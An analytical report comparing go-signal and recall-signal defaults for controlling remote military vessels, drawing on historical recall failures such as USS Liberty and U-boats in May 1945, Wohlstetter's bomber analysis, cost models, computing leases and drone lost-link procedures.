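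Some writers have blamed the captain, 24-year-old Helmut Frömsdorf, saying he wanted a medal. Hamilton thinks it more likely that he never received the order. U-853 had a snorkel, an air mast that let it run its diesel engines under water, but it probably came up to use it for only about an hour a night. Radio reception weakened with depth, so the crew might have heard a garbled fragment at best. The attack did not violate standing instructions, because headquarters had told captains in December to go closer inshore if they found no targets elsewhere.

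This evidence is indirect. Two of the wartime documents that Hamilton cites mainly concern trouble sending messages rather than receiving them, and U-853's war diary was lost when the boat sank. Sea History (2021) leaves open whether the captain missed the order or ignored it. The American commanders hunting U-853 could not have told which had happened, because he would have behaved the same way in either case.

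U-881 was also probably unaware of the order when an American ship sank it on 6 May, killing everyone aboard. U-2336 had left Norway on 1 May. Late on 7 May, three days after the order, it sank the merchant ships *Avondale Park* and *Sneland I* off the east coast of Scotland, killing nine men. Its captain, Emil Klusmeier, said that he had not received the order. He had a motive to say so even if it was false, but submerged boats did miss signals, and nobody has proved him wrong.

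Other crews clearly heard that the war was ending. Five submarines surrendered to US Navy ships at sea, among them U-234, which was carrying uranium oxide to Japan. The captains of two more, U-530 and U-977, disobeyed the instruction to surrender and went to Argentina, arriving in July and August, but they did not go on attacking ships.

### USS Liberty, June 1967

*Liberty* was an American signals intelligence ship armed only with four machine guns. Its orders of 1 June sent it to the eastern Mediterranean and allowed it to come within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel. War broke out between the two countries on 5 June. The US Sixth Fleet pulled its carriers back to 100 miles that day, but nobody changed *Liberty*'s orders until late on 7 June. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967), from an inquiry that began the day after the attack, reconstructs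 what happened next. The times below are in Greenwich time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June, 22:30 | The Joint Chiefs order *Liberty* to stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel. An Army message center sends the order to the Pacific by mistake |
| 23:50 | The Joint Chiefs' reconnaissance center telephones US naval headquarters in London to make the distance 100 miles |
| 8 June, 01:10 | The Joint Chiefs put the 100-mile order in writing. It too goes to the Pacific |
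| 03:25 | London obtains the written order and its reference number, and agrees to act |
| 04:55 | Sixth Fleet acknowledges the order after trouble with atmospheric interference |
| 06:30 | Sixth Fleet staff have a message to *Liberty* ready for release |
| 09:13 | A senior officer releases it |
| 10:35 | The fleet transmits it to a relay station in Morocco |
| 12:10 | Israeli aircraft attack *Liberty*, and torpedo boats follow |
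| 15:25 | A station at Asmara, in Eritrea, broadcasts the order on the channel *Liberty* had been monitoring |

The attack killed 34 men and injured 171, according to *Attack on the USS Liberty*, which places the ship about 13 nautical miles off the Egyptian coast. Israel said its forces had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one.

Most of these delays had ordinary causes. A clerk saw a fleet unit among the addressees and assumed that it was in the Pacific, where most such messages went. The London staff could not move ships on a spoken order unless a general or admiral gave it or they had proof of a written order. A secure telephone line or an authentication code did not count as proof. The staff asked the American headquarters in Germany for the reference number, but officers there thought London was already acting, so about three hours passed while each headquarters waited for the other.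 At Sixth Fleet, the officer who had to release the message was preparing a press briefing to rebut Egyptian claims that the fleet was helping Israel. An operator at Asmara then sent the message to Greece, and operators there sent it back.

The ship had reported making 16.5 knots on its way to the area. At that speed it would have needed about five hours to get from 13 to 100 miles offshore, so the order had to arrive by roughly 07:00 for the ship to be outside the limit before the attack. Sixth Fleet's message was ready half an hour before that deadline, so prompt release and correct routing might just have gotten the ship out in time, even after the delay in London.

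Five messages were sent in all, and none had reached USS Liberty by 12:00, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. One may have arrived in the last few minutes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* says this message told the crew to carry out an earlier order, identified only by its reference, which they had never received. A recall that refers to another message for its instruction works only if both messages arrive.

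Headquarters was slow to notice any of this because *Liberty* was usually quiet. The crew had to stop listening while they transmitted, and they had warned on 2 June that position reports might be late. Their reports for the next four days were delayed behind more urgent traffic, and two were filed without being delivered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff inquiry found that the warning had "lulled all echelons" into accepting the silence. Commanders assumed that the ship was on schedule when it was almost a day ahead. On 6 June, Sixth Fleet asked *Liberty* to acknowledge a set of instructions. It began tracing the message when no answer came, but the trace was still running when the attack began.

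Divided responsibility made things worse. The Joint Chiefs set *Liberty*'s route, while Sixth Fleet had nominal control of the ship from 7 June. The fleet's commander told the inquiry he would have moved the ship on 5 June if he had had full control and a clear idea of the mission. But he also said he would have put it where it was, in case he needed it for an evacuation. The staff in Washington who planned the ship's movements did not know until late on 7 June that the rest of the fleet had moved back. A second team of investigators later retraced the errors and was somewhat more critical, according to a history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

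### The Japanese carrier force of 1941

The six Japanese aircraft carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed under a mixture of the two defaults. They left the Kuril Islands on 26 November 1941, while Japanese diplomats were still negotiating in Washington, and attacked 12 days later. The force kept radio silence but listened for broadcasts from Japan.

The Japanese carrier force sent to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 had orders that let it cross the Pacific without further permission but required it to turn back if talks with the United States succeeded. The date of the attack was left to a later message. Japan's leaders decided on war at a conference on 1 December, and the next day Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander in chief, sent the coded phrase "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208", which set the attack for 8 December, Japanese time. The force therefore crossed under a continue-unless-recalled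 order but needed a go signal to attack. If that signal had not arrived, the carriers would have been in mid-ocean without an attack date.

This arrangement let the Japanese government start a 12-day voyage before it had decided whether to attack. RAND's fail-safe procedure later let American presidents do the same with flights of some hours. Once the go signal had arrived, though, only a recall could have stopped the carriers during the remaining six days. Yamamoto was unsure how his officers would respond to one. His biographer Hiroyuki Agawa describes a meeting in mid-November at which Yamamoto told his commanders to turn back if ordered, even if the aircraft had already taken off. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who was to lead the force, objected that this was hardly possible and would ruin morale. Yamamoto answered that any officer who could not obey such an order should resign at once.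 None resigned. Because the talks failed, no recall was sent, and it is not known whether Nagumo would have obeyed one.

### Why recalls failed

We cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases because failed recalls leave more evidence than successful ones. An attack after a ceasefire leaves wreckage, survivors and often an official inquiry, but a submarine captain who heard the order on 4 May 1945 and obeyed it left little to investigate. Even for May 1945, the easiest case to count, a tally of boats that attacked and boats that surrendered would miss those that heard the order late but met no ships in the meantime.

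The failures do have identifiable causes, and some of them would matter less under a go-signal rule.

| Cause | Example | Would a go-signal rule have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | *Liberty* kept its old orders for two days after the fleet moved back | Only if the outbreak of war had cancelled its earlier permission |
| Delayed | *Liberty*'s 100-mile order took more than 15 hours to reach the right broadcast | Only if its earlier permission had already run out |
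| Not received | U-2336, and probably U-853 and U-881 | Yes, if each attack had needed recent permission |
| Not believed | *Shenandoah*'s officers dismissed the newspapers | Yes, because doubtful news would not have been a reason to continue |
| Disobeyed | Nelson at Copenhagen | No |

At Copenhagen in 1801, Nelson's superior, Sir Hyde Parker, hoisted the signal to break off the battle. Nelson ignored it and won, though some historians think Parker meant only to give him permission to withdraw. The 1995 Navy publication credits Copenhagen, among other victories, partly to Nelson's way of encouraging initiative. A navy that admires captains for acting on their own judgment must expect some of them to decide for themselves whether to obey a recall. A go-signal rule would not have helped here either, since a captain who ignores an order to stop can also proceed without an order to go.

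The rule would have saved the whalers by making *Shenandoah*'s cruise impossible. No Confederate office had a regular way to reach the ship, and the newspapers its crew captured on 22 June were two months old. If Waddell had needed permission issued that spring to attack, he would have had to stop long before he reached the Bering Sea, whether or not the war was still on. The Confederate navy would have rejected such a rule in 1864, when it still hoped that raiders would hurt Northern trade.

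The German submarines would have faced a milder version of the same problem. A boat that could miss a ceasefire order could as easily miss a go signal, and some crews would have gone home with unused torpedoes while Germany still wanted them to fight. But Dönitz's headquarters could repeat a broadcast every night, and a boat using its snorkel had to come near the surface regularly. If each go signal had been valid for several days, missing one broadcast would not have mattered much.

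The type of go-signal rule matters most in the case of the *Liberty*. Requiring a single permission for the whole voyage would have made no difference, because the Joint Chiefs wanted the ship near the coast on 1 June and would have sent the go signal. If the ship had needed new permission to approach once the war began, it would have stayed out at sea when a clerk misrouted its messages to the Pacific, and the United States would have lost some intelligence.

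## Comparing the two defaults at a single decision point

Go signals and recall signals can both fail, so the choice between the defaults depends on which failure does more harm. Wohlstetter (1958) compared the two failures for nuclear bombers in a single paragraph near the end of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay mostly about whether American forces could survive a surprise attack.

Wohlstetter imagined bombers taking off on a serious but ambiguous warning. Under positive control, a bomber turns back unless it receives a message to go on. If the alarm is false, nobody sends that message, so every bomber comes home even if radios fail. If the attack is real and some radios fail, the bombers that hear nothing turn back and the others continue. He called this loss "only a small percentage diminution of the force".

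Under continue-unless-recalled, radio failures do no harm in a real attack. In a false alarm, though, one bomber or a few might miss the recall, fly on without the rest and start a war. He thought this was "perhaps the worst" of the many poor ways to start one.

Under positive control, the harm grows with each failed radio, because each one removes another bomber from the strike. Under continue-unless-recalled, the first failure may cause nearly all the damage, since one hydrogen bomb on a Soviet city could start a war even if no second bomber followed.

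Wohlstetter also considered keeping the bombers on the ground until the evidence was beyond doubt. That would avoid both errors, but it would leave the bombers easier to destroy, which he thought would make an attack more likely.

### Many bombers and many alarms

Wohlstetter wrote that with "many hundreds of vehicles" and repeated false alarms, the probability of accidental war would "rapidly approach certainty", but he gave no failure rate. A 5 percent chance of a missed message is enough to test this claim. That figure matches the 95 percent success rate that General White, the Air Force chief of staff, gave for the go signal in a 1958 memorandum, which the State Department later published.

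If each vehicle has a 95 percent chance of receiving a recall, the chance that all N vehicles receive it is 0.95^N. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95^N.

| Vehicles launched | At least one misses the recall, one false alarm | At least one misses a recall, four false alarms | Average number that wrongly turn back under positive control, one real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 0.05 |
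| 10 | 40% | 87% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 98% | 1 |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

Four is a realistic number of alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, lists four "threat assessment conferences" between October 1979 and June 1980. Officers called these conferences when a possible attack seemed serious enough to involve people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The causes were a decaying rocket body, simulated data fed into the warning computers, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. If SAC had launched just ten bombers each time with orders to continue unless recalled, the chance of at least one missed recall would have been 87 percent.

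Even with better radios, there would have been a substantial risk of a bomber missing the recall. If one message in 1,000 failed to arrive, a force of 168 bombers, roughly the alert force of late 1957, would have had a 15 percent chance of at least one missing the recall in a single false alarm, and a 49 percent chance over four. Getting the risk below 1 percent per alarm would have required a failure rate of about one message in 17,000.

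These figures are for missed recalls, and not every missed recall would have caused a war. Soviet defenses might have shot the bomber down, or its crew might have realized that something was wrong. A fuller estimate would need a probability for each of those steps and the rate at which alarms occur. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses tools suited to this kind of estimate to study how either country might misinterpret a false alarm. It combines fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures lead to a large one, with Poisson processes, which describe events that occur at random over time.

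### When one fault affects every vehicle

The table assumes that failures are independent, so one bomber's broken radio does not affect whether the next bomber's radio works. Uncrewed vessels that share a satellite network fit this assumption poorly. The Starlink outage of August 2025 cut off two dozen of them at once. On 14 October 2026, a partial failure of Starshield, SpaceX's Pentagon-funded satellite network, hampered communications within the Ukrainian military, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026).

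Adding vehicles can make failures more likely. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) describes US Navy tests in April 2025 in which Starlink struggled to keep a solid connection because controlling several boats and aircraft together used so much data. A Navy safety report attributed the trouble to "multiple-vehicle load" and to problems in other companies' radio and network equipment. In that situation, a failure rate measured on one vessel would underestimate the rate for a fleet.

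If 24 vessels each have a 5 percent chance of missing a recall message and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one vessel misses it is 71 percent. If every failure comes from the same outage, that chance is 5 percent, but all 24 vessels miss the recall when the outage occurs. The average number of vessels that miss it is 1.2 in both cases.

For nuclear bombers, where one stray aircraft could be nearly as bad as 24, shared failures therefore make continue-unless-recalled less dangerous than the table suggests. They also make positive control more disruptive, because a shared outage would send the whole force home one time in 20. Independent failures would usually send home one or two vessels out of 24, and the rest could cover for them.

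Wohlstetter's "small percentage" thus holds only if most radios keep working. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, gave reason to doubt that they would. They considered a surprise missile attack on American headquarters and bomber bases, and expected only a very small percentage of the control rooms, landlines and radio equipment to survive. Positive control would still have prevented a stray bomber from starting a war by accident, but many bombers already in the air would have turned back during a real attack, far more than Wohlstetter's 1958 essay implied.

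### A rule for a single vehicle

Wohlstetter did not express his comparison as a formula, so the model below is original to this report. It covers a single vehicle at a single decision point.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 missions, the government still wants 980 when the vehicles reach the decision point and has changed its mind about the other 20. Five percent of messages fail to arrive. Under positive control, commanders send 980 go signals and 49 are lost, which causes 49 false aborts. Under continue-unless-recalled, they send 20 recalls and one is lost, which causes one false continuation. Positive control is the better default if one false continuation does more harm than 49 false aborts.

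In general, let p be the chance that the mission is no longer wanted and q the chance that the vehicle misses a message. Let F be the loss from a false continuation and A the loss from a false abort.

| Default | When it goes wrong | Average cost per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The mission is still wanted and the go signal is missed | (1 − p) × q × A |
| Continue-unless-recalled | The mission is no longer wanted and the recall is missed | p × q × F |

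Positive control costs less on average when pqF is greater than (1 − p)qA. Both sides contain q, so it cancels:

pF > (1 − p)A

Dividing both sides by pA gives the number of times larger F must be than A, which is (1 − p)/p.

| Chance that the mission is no longer wanted (p) | Positive control is better if F is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × A |
| 2% | 49 × A |
| 10% | 9 × A |
| 50% | 1 × A |
| 90% | 0.11 × A |

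The quality of the link doesn't affect which default is better. If the link gets worse and 10 percent of messages go missing, the 1,000 missions produce 98 false aborts under positive control or two false continuations under continue-unless-recalled, and the ratio is still 49 to 1. A worse link only increases the harm from choosing the wrong default.

So in this model, better satellite links do not give a navy a reason to switch to continue-unless-recalled. Poor links cause more false aborts under positive control, but they are not a reason to prefer the other default. People who disagree about the default for a given mission must disagree about how likely the government is to change its mind or how bad each error would be.

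### Bombers, surveys and patrols

For bombers that take off on a doubtful warning, p is high because most warnings are false. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American warning officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. None of the detections was an attack, and the officers had never called a "missile attack conference", the final stage, which would have included the president. Most of those detections were too weak to justify launching bombers, so we can't calculate p from them for alarms strong enough to launch them, but 90 percent seems cautious.

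When p is 90 percent, positive control is better if a false continuation does more than about a ninth as much harm as a false abort. In Wohlstetter's case, a false abort removes one bomber from a strike by hundreds. A false continuation may start a nuclear war, in which Wohlstetter and Rowen estimated that between 60 million and 160 million Americans might die, depending on the country's defenses. If p were only 2 percent, a false continuation would have to do more than 49 times as much harm as a false abort. Positive control would still be better, because few people would risk a nuclear war to keep 49 bombers in a strike.

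The rule needs a correction when one false continuation causes the whole disaster, because a second stray bomber adds little to a war that the first has already started. q then no longer cancels exactly. With 100 bombers, independent failures and a 5 percent failure rate, the threshold for F is about five times the value in the table. At a p of 90 percent, it rises from 0.11 to 0.56 times A, and the harm from nuclear war still far exceeds it.

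Suppose a government deliberates for weeks and then sends an unarmed vessel to map the seabed for a month. The officials knew what they were ordering and had no false alarm to correct, so p might be around 2 percent, though this is an assumption and the real figure would vary by government and mission. If the vessel misses a recall, it collects data that nobody needs and might draw a protest if the waters are disputed. If it misses a go signal, it wastes the voyage out and leaves the map unfinished. F could well be smaller than A, in which case continue-unless-recalled would be the better default even if the government changed its mind half the time.

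A conventional patrol is a closer case. A vessel that stays near a foreign coast after its government has promised to withdraw it could damage negotiations, so suppose F is ten times A. Positive control is then better only if p is above 9 percent. If p is 2 percent, positive control is better only if F is more than 49 times A, which means the government would rather abandon 49 useful patrols than let one unwanted patrol continue.

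The argument for positive control of bombers therefore does not automatically apply to other missions. It relied on a high chance that the mission was a mistake and on the enormous harm that would result if a mistaken mission went ahead, and neither condition holds for a routine patrol. Other bombers could also cover for those that turned back, whereas a vessel patrolling alone has no substitute.

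The result can change during a single voyage. If the vessel on patrol also carries mines, and one of them might sink a merchant ship after a ceasefire, F for the minelaying could easily be more than 49 times the harm of leaving the mines unlaid. With the same 2 percent chance of stale intent, the vessel would then have reason to patrol until recalled but to lay mines only on a go signal. The 2 percent may also rise during the voyage, because a month-old order is more likely to be out of date than one from yesterday. This is a reason for repeated check-ins.

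### Where the rule breaks down

The model gives both signals the same chance of failing, but in practice the chances will often differ. If g is the chance of missing a go signal and r is the chance of missing a recall, positive control is better when prF is greater than (1 − p)gA, so the threshold in the table must be multiplied by g/r.

For SAC, g was probably larger than r. Headquarters would send a recall after a false alarm, with its radio stations intact, but would send a go signal after an attack that had destroyed many of them. If g were 60 percent and r were 5 percent, the threshold would be 12 times higher. At a p of 90 percent, F would have to exceed 1.3 times A, so positive control would still be the better default for nuclear bombers. In a conventional war, where A and F might be closer, a factor of 12 could make continue-unless-recalled the better default.

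For a vessel at sea, r may be the larger. Commanders can schedule a go signal for when the vessel will be listening, but they may need to recall it at any time, perhaps just after it has submerged. If the vessel misses 10 percent of recalls and only 2 percent of go signals, the threshold when p is 2 percent falls from 49 to about 10. For the patrol in the earlier example, where F is ten times A, the choice between the two defaults would then be almost evenly balanced. An enemy who chooses which signal to block can push the ratio further in either direction.

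F and A may also have no common unit. Wohlstetter and Rowen could compare two outcomes of a nuclear war because they measured both in deaths. When asked the difference between 60 million and 160 million dead, they answered "100 million". A wasted patrol is harder to compare with an attack that a government had already forbidden, especially if part of the harm is that the government did not control its own forces.

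The rule can still help without exact costs if officials can say how many useful missions they would give up to prevent one unwanted attack. For a mission with a p of 2 percent, they should prefer continue-unless-recalled if that number is below 49. If they would give up any number of missions, however large, F is in effect infinite and positive control is the better default however small p is. Some people would take this position on any use of force without current authority, and averages can't guide their choice.

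Silence can also be evidence of what the commanders want. Under positive control, 69 of the 1,000 vehicles receive no signal, 49 because they missed their go signal and 20 because their commanders never sent one. A vehicle that receives nothing therefore has a 29 percent chance of being on a mission that is no longer wanted. Under continue-unless-recalled, 981 vehicles receive no signal, and only one of them should have stopped. The commanders and the crew or software must agree on the default before departure. Otherwise, a commander might send nothing, believing that silence will stop the vehicle, while the vehicle continues because it has received no recall.

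More dangerously, silence may be evidence of war, since an enemy may destroy the links as part of an attack. SAC officers faced this problem in November 1961, when their warning lines went dead and for about four minutes they did not know why. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, reported that they saw two explanations, an attack or an equipment fault, and that both seemed unlikely. There was no intelligence of Soviet preparations for a strike, and the duplicate circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible.

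The officers believed the lines were independent, which made the silence look more like war than it should have. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack that night was one in 10,000 and that an attack was certain to cut the lines. If the lines were independent and equipment faults cut all of them on one night in a million, the silence would imply a 99 percent chance of war. But the lines all ran through one relay station. If equipment faults therefore cut all of them on one night in 1,000, the chance of war would be only 9 percent.

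Evidence of this kind is a reason against positive control. If crews are more likely to hear nothing when their headquarters has been destroyed, then silence at the fail-safe point suggests that the president may have wanted to send the go signal and couldn't. Wohlstetter and Rowen still opposed letting crews attack on that basis, arguing that treating "the mere non-receipt of a message" as a cue for war would make accidental war much more likely. They wanted the government to spend more on communications that could survive an attack, so that crews would not have to guess.

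The United States also installed sensors to help its command posts tell a broken link from an attack. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* describes these "bomb alarms", which stood near cities and military sites. Each alarm showed green in normal conditions, yellow if it lost contact and red if it detected a nuclear flash. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States in November 1965, every alarm in the area should have turned yellow. Circuit errors turned two alarms in different cities red, and the command center of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert.

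## Renewing authority over several weeks

A single go signal at the start of a 28-day patrol can't show that the government still wants the mission on day 24. Commanders can instead send go signals at regular intervals. Each signal lets the vessel continue for a limited time, called the authorization period. If the period ends before a new signal arrives, the vessel carries out its expiry action, which might be to go home, wait or disarm.

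During an authorization period, the vessel follows its existing orders even if it receives no messages, as it would under continue-unless-recalled. When the period ends, the vessel stops if it has not received a renewal. A period as long as the voyage would be the same as continue-unless-recalled, and with a period of zero the vessel would need approval before every act. Choosing between the two defaults is therefore largely a matter of deciding how long the period should be.

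### Leases in computing

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A computer can save time by keeping its own copy of a file it reads often, but the copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original on the server, and the server can't notify a computer it can't reach. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) proposed that permission to use the copy should expire. A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time".

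In their example, a workstation fetches a program from the server with a ten-second lease. Five seconds later, it can run its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to request an extension, and it gets the new version if the program has changed. During the lease, the server can't change the program without the workstation's approval. To install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease expires before installing the new version.

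The lapse is safe because the server has a record of when the silent workstation will stop using the old copy. Similarly, if the authorization period were three days and commanders sent their last go signal on Monday, they would know by Thursday that the vessel had lost its permission, even if they couldn't contact it. A server that has crashed and lost its records can also recover by waiting as long as the longest lease it ever granted. A government that took over in the middle of a war could likewise wait for the authorizations of its predecessor's vessels to expire, which would have been impossible with *Shenandoah* because its orders had no end date.

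The comparison is imperfect because a government can't always postpone a ceasefire for three days. Gray and Cheriton's server postpones a change until the lease ends, so no workstation ever uses an outdated copy, but a vessel may act on stale intent until its authorization period ends.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should be. If N computers each read a file R times a second, and the lease lasts t seconds after allowing for delays, renewals cost the server this many messages a second:

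2NR / (1 + Rt)

Without a lease, every read needs a request and a reply, so if N computers each read the file R times a second, the server handles 2NR messages a second. With a lease, the server must handle up to NSW messages a second to get approval for changes, where W is how many times a second each computer changes the file and S is how many computers hold a copy. A lease reduces the total only if reads are common enough relative to changes (2R > SW) and the lease is long enough for each renewal to cover several reads.

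In the system they measured, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut renewal messages to about 10 percent of the level with no lease, and a 30-second lease would have cut them to about 4 percent. Most of the reduction came in the first few seconds. At ten seconds, the server's total traffic was within 5 percent of what a permanent lease would have produced, so they recommended about ten seconds, or up to 30 on slow networks. They assumed that failures were too rare to affect the average. That assumption would be unsafe for a submerged vessel, so only the general pattern applies there.

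Gray and Cheriton discuss the Andrew file system, which had tried both extremes. Its prototype checked with the server every time somebody opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server. In the revised version, which was continue-unless-recalled, computers could use their copies until the server notified them of a change. If the notice failed to arrive, a computer kept working with the old file until it next contacted the server. Andrew's designers limited this error by having computers check in every ten minutes, but Gray and Cheriton thought a short lease would avoid it.

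Leases depend on clocks. A workstation with a slow clock keeps using a lease after it has expired on the server, while one with a fast clock just renews too early. The safe course is to subtract an allowance for clock error from every lease period. A vessel would need the same allowance, and its designers would have to ensure that restarting the computer did not start a new period.

### Daily go signals for 28 days

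Suppose commanders send a go signal every day of a 28-day patrol, and the vessel has a 5 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance of receiving all 28 is 0.95^28, or 24 percent, so if one miss ends the mission, ordinary radio trouble would stop about three-quarters of the missions that the government still wanted.

A period that outlasts a miss or two changes the result dramatically.

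| Misses in a row that end the mission | Wanted missions stopped within 28 days | Longest time on outdated orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 1 day |
| 2 | 6% | 2 days |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3 days |
| 4 | 0.015% | 4 days |

The chance of missing three particular signals in a row is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. A run of three can start on any of 26 days, so the chance of one occurring during the mission is about 0.3 percent. The drawback is that the vessel may continue for three more days if the government changes its mind just after the vessel has received a signal.

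Continue-unless-recalled also does well on these assumptions. If commanders repeat the recall every day, the vessel has a 95 percent chance of receiving it at the first attempt and a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing three in a row. A recalled vessel would usually stop sooner than one whose commanders stopped sending go signals, since the latter would continue until its three days ran out. Commanders can combine the two methods by sending a recall and relying on expiry if it fails, much as Gray and Cheriton's server requests approval before it waits.

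The two defaults lead to different outcomes mainly when an outage is long. If a vessel's antenna breaks just after it receives its renewal signal on day 10, its permission expires on day 13 under positive control with a three-day renewal period, but under continue-unless-recalled it lays its mines on day 24 even if its commanders broadcast a recall.

Long outages also undermine the 0.3 percent figure. Suppose the vessel still misses 5 percent of its signals on average, but always in outages that block four in a row. About 30 percent of patrols would then have at least one such outage, and a three-day period would end all of those missions. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a navy also needs to know how long its outages last to tell whether three days is long enough.

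### Choosing the authorization period

The older an order is, the less likely it is to reflect what the government wants now. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that the government stops wanting the mission, the chance that it has stopped within n days is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 7 percent after a week, 13 percent after two weeks and 25 percent after 28 days. Under the rule for a single decision, positive control is the better default on day 1 only if a false continuation is more than 99 times as bad as a false abort. By day 28, it need only be about three times as bad.

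The 1 percent rate is an assumption, and the real rate would vary. Governments tend to change their minds during negotiations or after something has gone badly wrong, so an order may still be almost as current after a quiet week but become outdated after a single telephone call.

A go signal renews an order only if someone has reconsidered the order before sending the signal. If a program on shore sends the signal automatically every morning, its arrival shows only that the program is running and the link works.

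The table below compares how orders age with how long outages last. It assumes that a lost link has the same chance of returning each day, however long it has been down.

| Authorization period | Outages that outlast it, if they average 1 day | Outages that outlast it, if they average 3 days | Chance that the orders are stale when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37% | 72% | 1% |
| 3 days | 5% | 37% | 3% |
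| 7 days | 0.1% | 10% | 7% |
| 14 days | almost none | 1% | 13% |

If outages average one day, extending the renewal period from three days to 14 saves few missions and raises the chance of stale orders from 3 to 13 percent. If outages average three days, a one-week period is easier to justify. The choice also depends on how much harm the vessel could do while its orders are stale, so a survey vessel could reasonably have a longer period than a minelayer on the same link.

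Real outages may not follow such a smooth pattern. The Starlink failure of August 2025 cut off the Navy's vessels for less than an hour, while a broken antenna may stay broken until the vessel gets home. If most outages are like one of these, the period only needs to be somewhat longer than the short ones. A longer period would not save a mission with a broken antenna, but it would let that mission run longer without supervision.

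Some outages are deliberate. Space Daily's *Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes how one private decision kept* (2026) recounts how Musk withheld Starlink coverage near Crimea in September 2022, which left Ukrainian sea drones offline mid-mission. Records of past equipment faults would be little help in predicting how long such an outage will last.

The renewal period must also be longer than any planned silence. A vessel with orders to hide for five days needs a period of more than five days, or its own plan will trigger the expiry action. The *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010), written for operators of an underwater research glider, warn against a similar mistake, which is setting the limit on time without communications too short for everything else in the mission to happen first.

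The authorization period can also vary with location. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021), the American general who commanded NATO's RQ-4D surveillance drone force, explains that when the main link fails, the aircraft keeps flying at 350 knots on the pilot's last instruction while it tries its backup links. It needs more than five miles to turn. Crews can therefore switch off the backup links near a border, so that the aircraft immediately either obeys or turns away. This in effect cuts the authorization period to almost nothing where a few extra minutes could cause an international incident. A vessel could similarly have permission for a week in mid-ocean but for only a few hours near another state's waters.

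Commanders could renew the permission of every vessel in a fleet with one broadcast. Gray and Cheriton suggested this approach for files that many computers share. The server regularly extends all the leases together and, when it needs to change one file, leaves that file out of the next extension. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues later refined the idea in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* with "volume leases", which cover whole groups of files. In a test on web traffic, volume leases cut server messages by up to 40 percent compared with ordinary leases.

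### What happens when permission runs out

Military drone crews program the aircraft's response to lost contact in advance. According to a NASA paper by Fern and colleagues, the drone usually flies home along a set route, although procedures vary considerably between aircraft and missions. Cantwell says a drone will often go to a holding area and wait for the link to return.

ItaMilRadar's *Technical problem for a USAF Global Hawk* (2022), from a site that tracks military flights, describes an American Global Hawk from Sicily that lost communications over Greece. The aircraft flew on for about 40 minutes, then turned for home. It regained contact when it reached the Ionian Sea and resumed its mission, having lost a few hours.

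The programmed response is also an order given earlier, and it can become outdated. Cantwell describes an aircraft instructed to hold for three hours and then go home. If it has two hours of fuel left when it loses contact, it will circle until it crashes. *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (Air Force Times, 2018) describes a Reaper that crashed after signal problems interfered with its pilot's attempt to update its emergency instructions before landing. U.S. Air Force investigators found that another drone, a Predator, probably received a corrupted emergency plan just before it lost contact. It flew toward the wrong place and descended until it hit the ground.

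Headquarters also cannot be sure that the response has begun. In a separate Predator crash, the crew thought the aircraft had lost contact completely and was flying its emergency plan. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, it was still receiving commands from a control station whose throttle was set to idle, so it lost altitude and crashed. Another Predator lost its link in September 2017, and searchers had not found the wreckage when U.S. Air Force investigators finished their work. A Predator that vanished in Afghanistan in July 2011 was carrying a Hellfire missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*.

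Accident reports leave out the many flights on which a lost-contact plan presumably worked, so these cases don't show how often such plans fail. But they suggest that each go signal should also update what the vessel will do if its authority expires, because a waiting area that was safe at departure might be in the middle of an enemy exercise three weeks later.

Research submersibles are closer to the vessels at issue here because they spend long periods at sea and make contact only when they surface. The Seaglider, which calls its base by satellite phone between dives, can operate under either default. According to its *Parameter Reference Manual*, the standard dive limit of zero lets it keep diving until a pilot or a fault, such as a flat battery, stops it. With any other limit, it stops after that many dives.

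The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide*, updated in June 2025, tells pilots to use the dive limit as a "safety catch" to ensure that somebody is monitoring the glider. If the limit is 40 and the glider is on dive 38, the pilot raises the limit to 50, which adds about two days at the guide's typical rate of one dive every five hours. If nobody raises the limit, the glider stays at the surface and calls repeatedly. Raising the limit is therefore a periodic go signal. It is already in routine use at sea, though for listening to marine sounds rather than for minelaying.

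In the University of Washington's version of the *Parameter Reference Manual* (APL-UW, 2021), the ordinary command to carry on leaves a stopped glider at the surface, and only a "resume" command sends it down again. According to the piloting guide, pilots should change the command back afterwards. Otherwise, a glider that stopped again would receive the old "resume" command at its next call and restart without a new decision. An armed vessel would need the same distinction, so that a routine message could not restart a lapsed attack.

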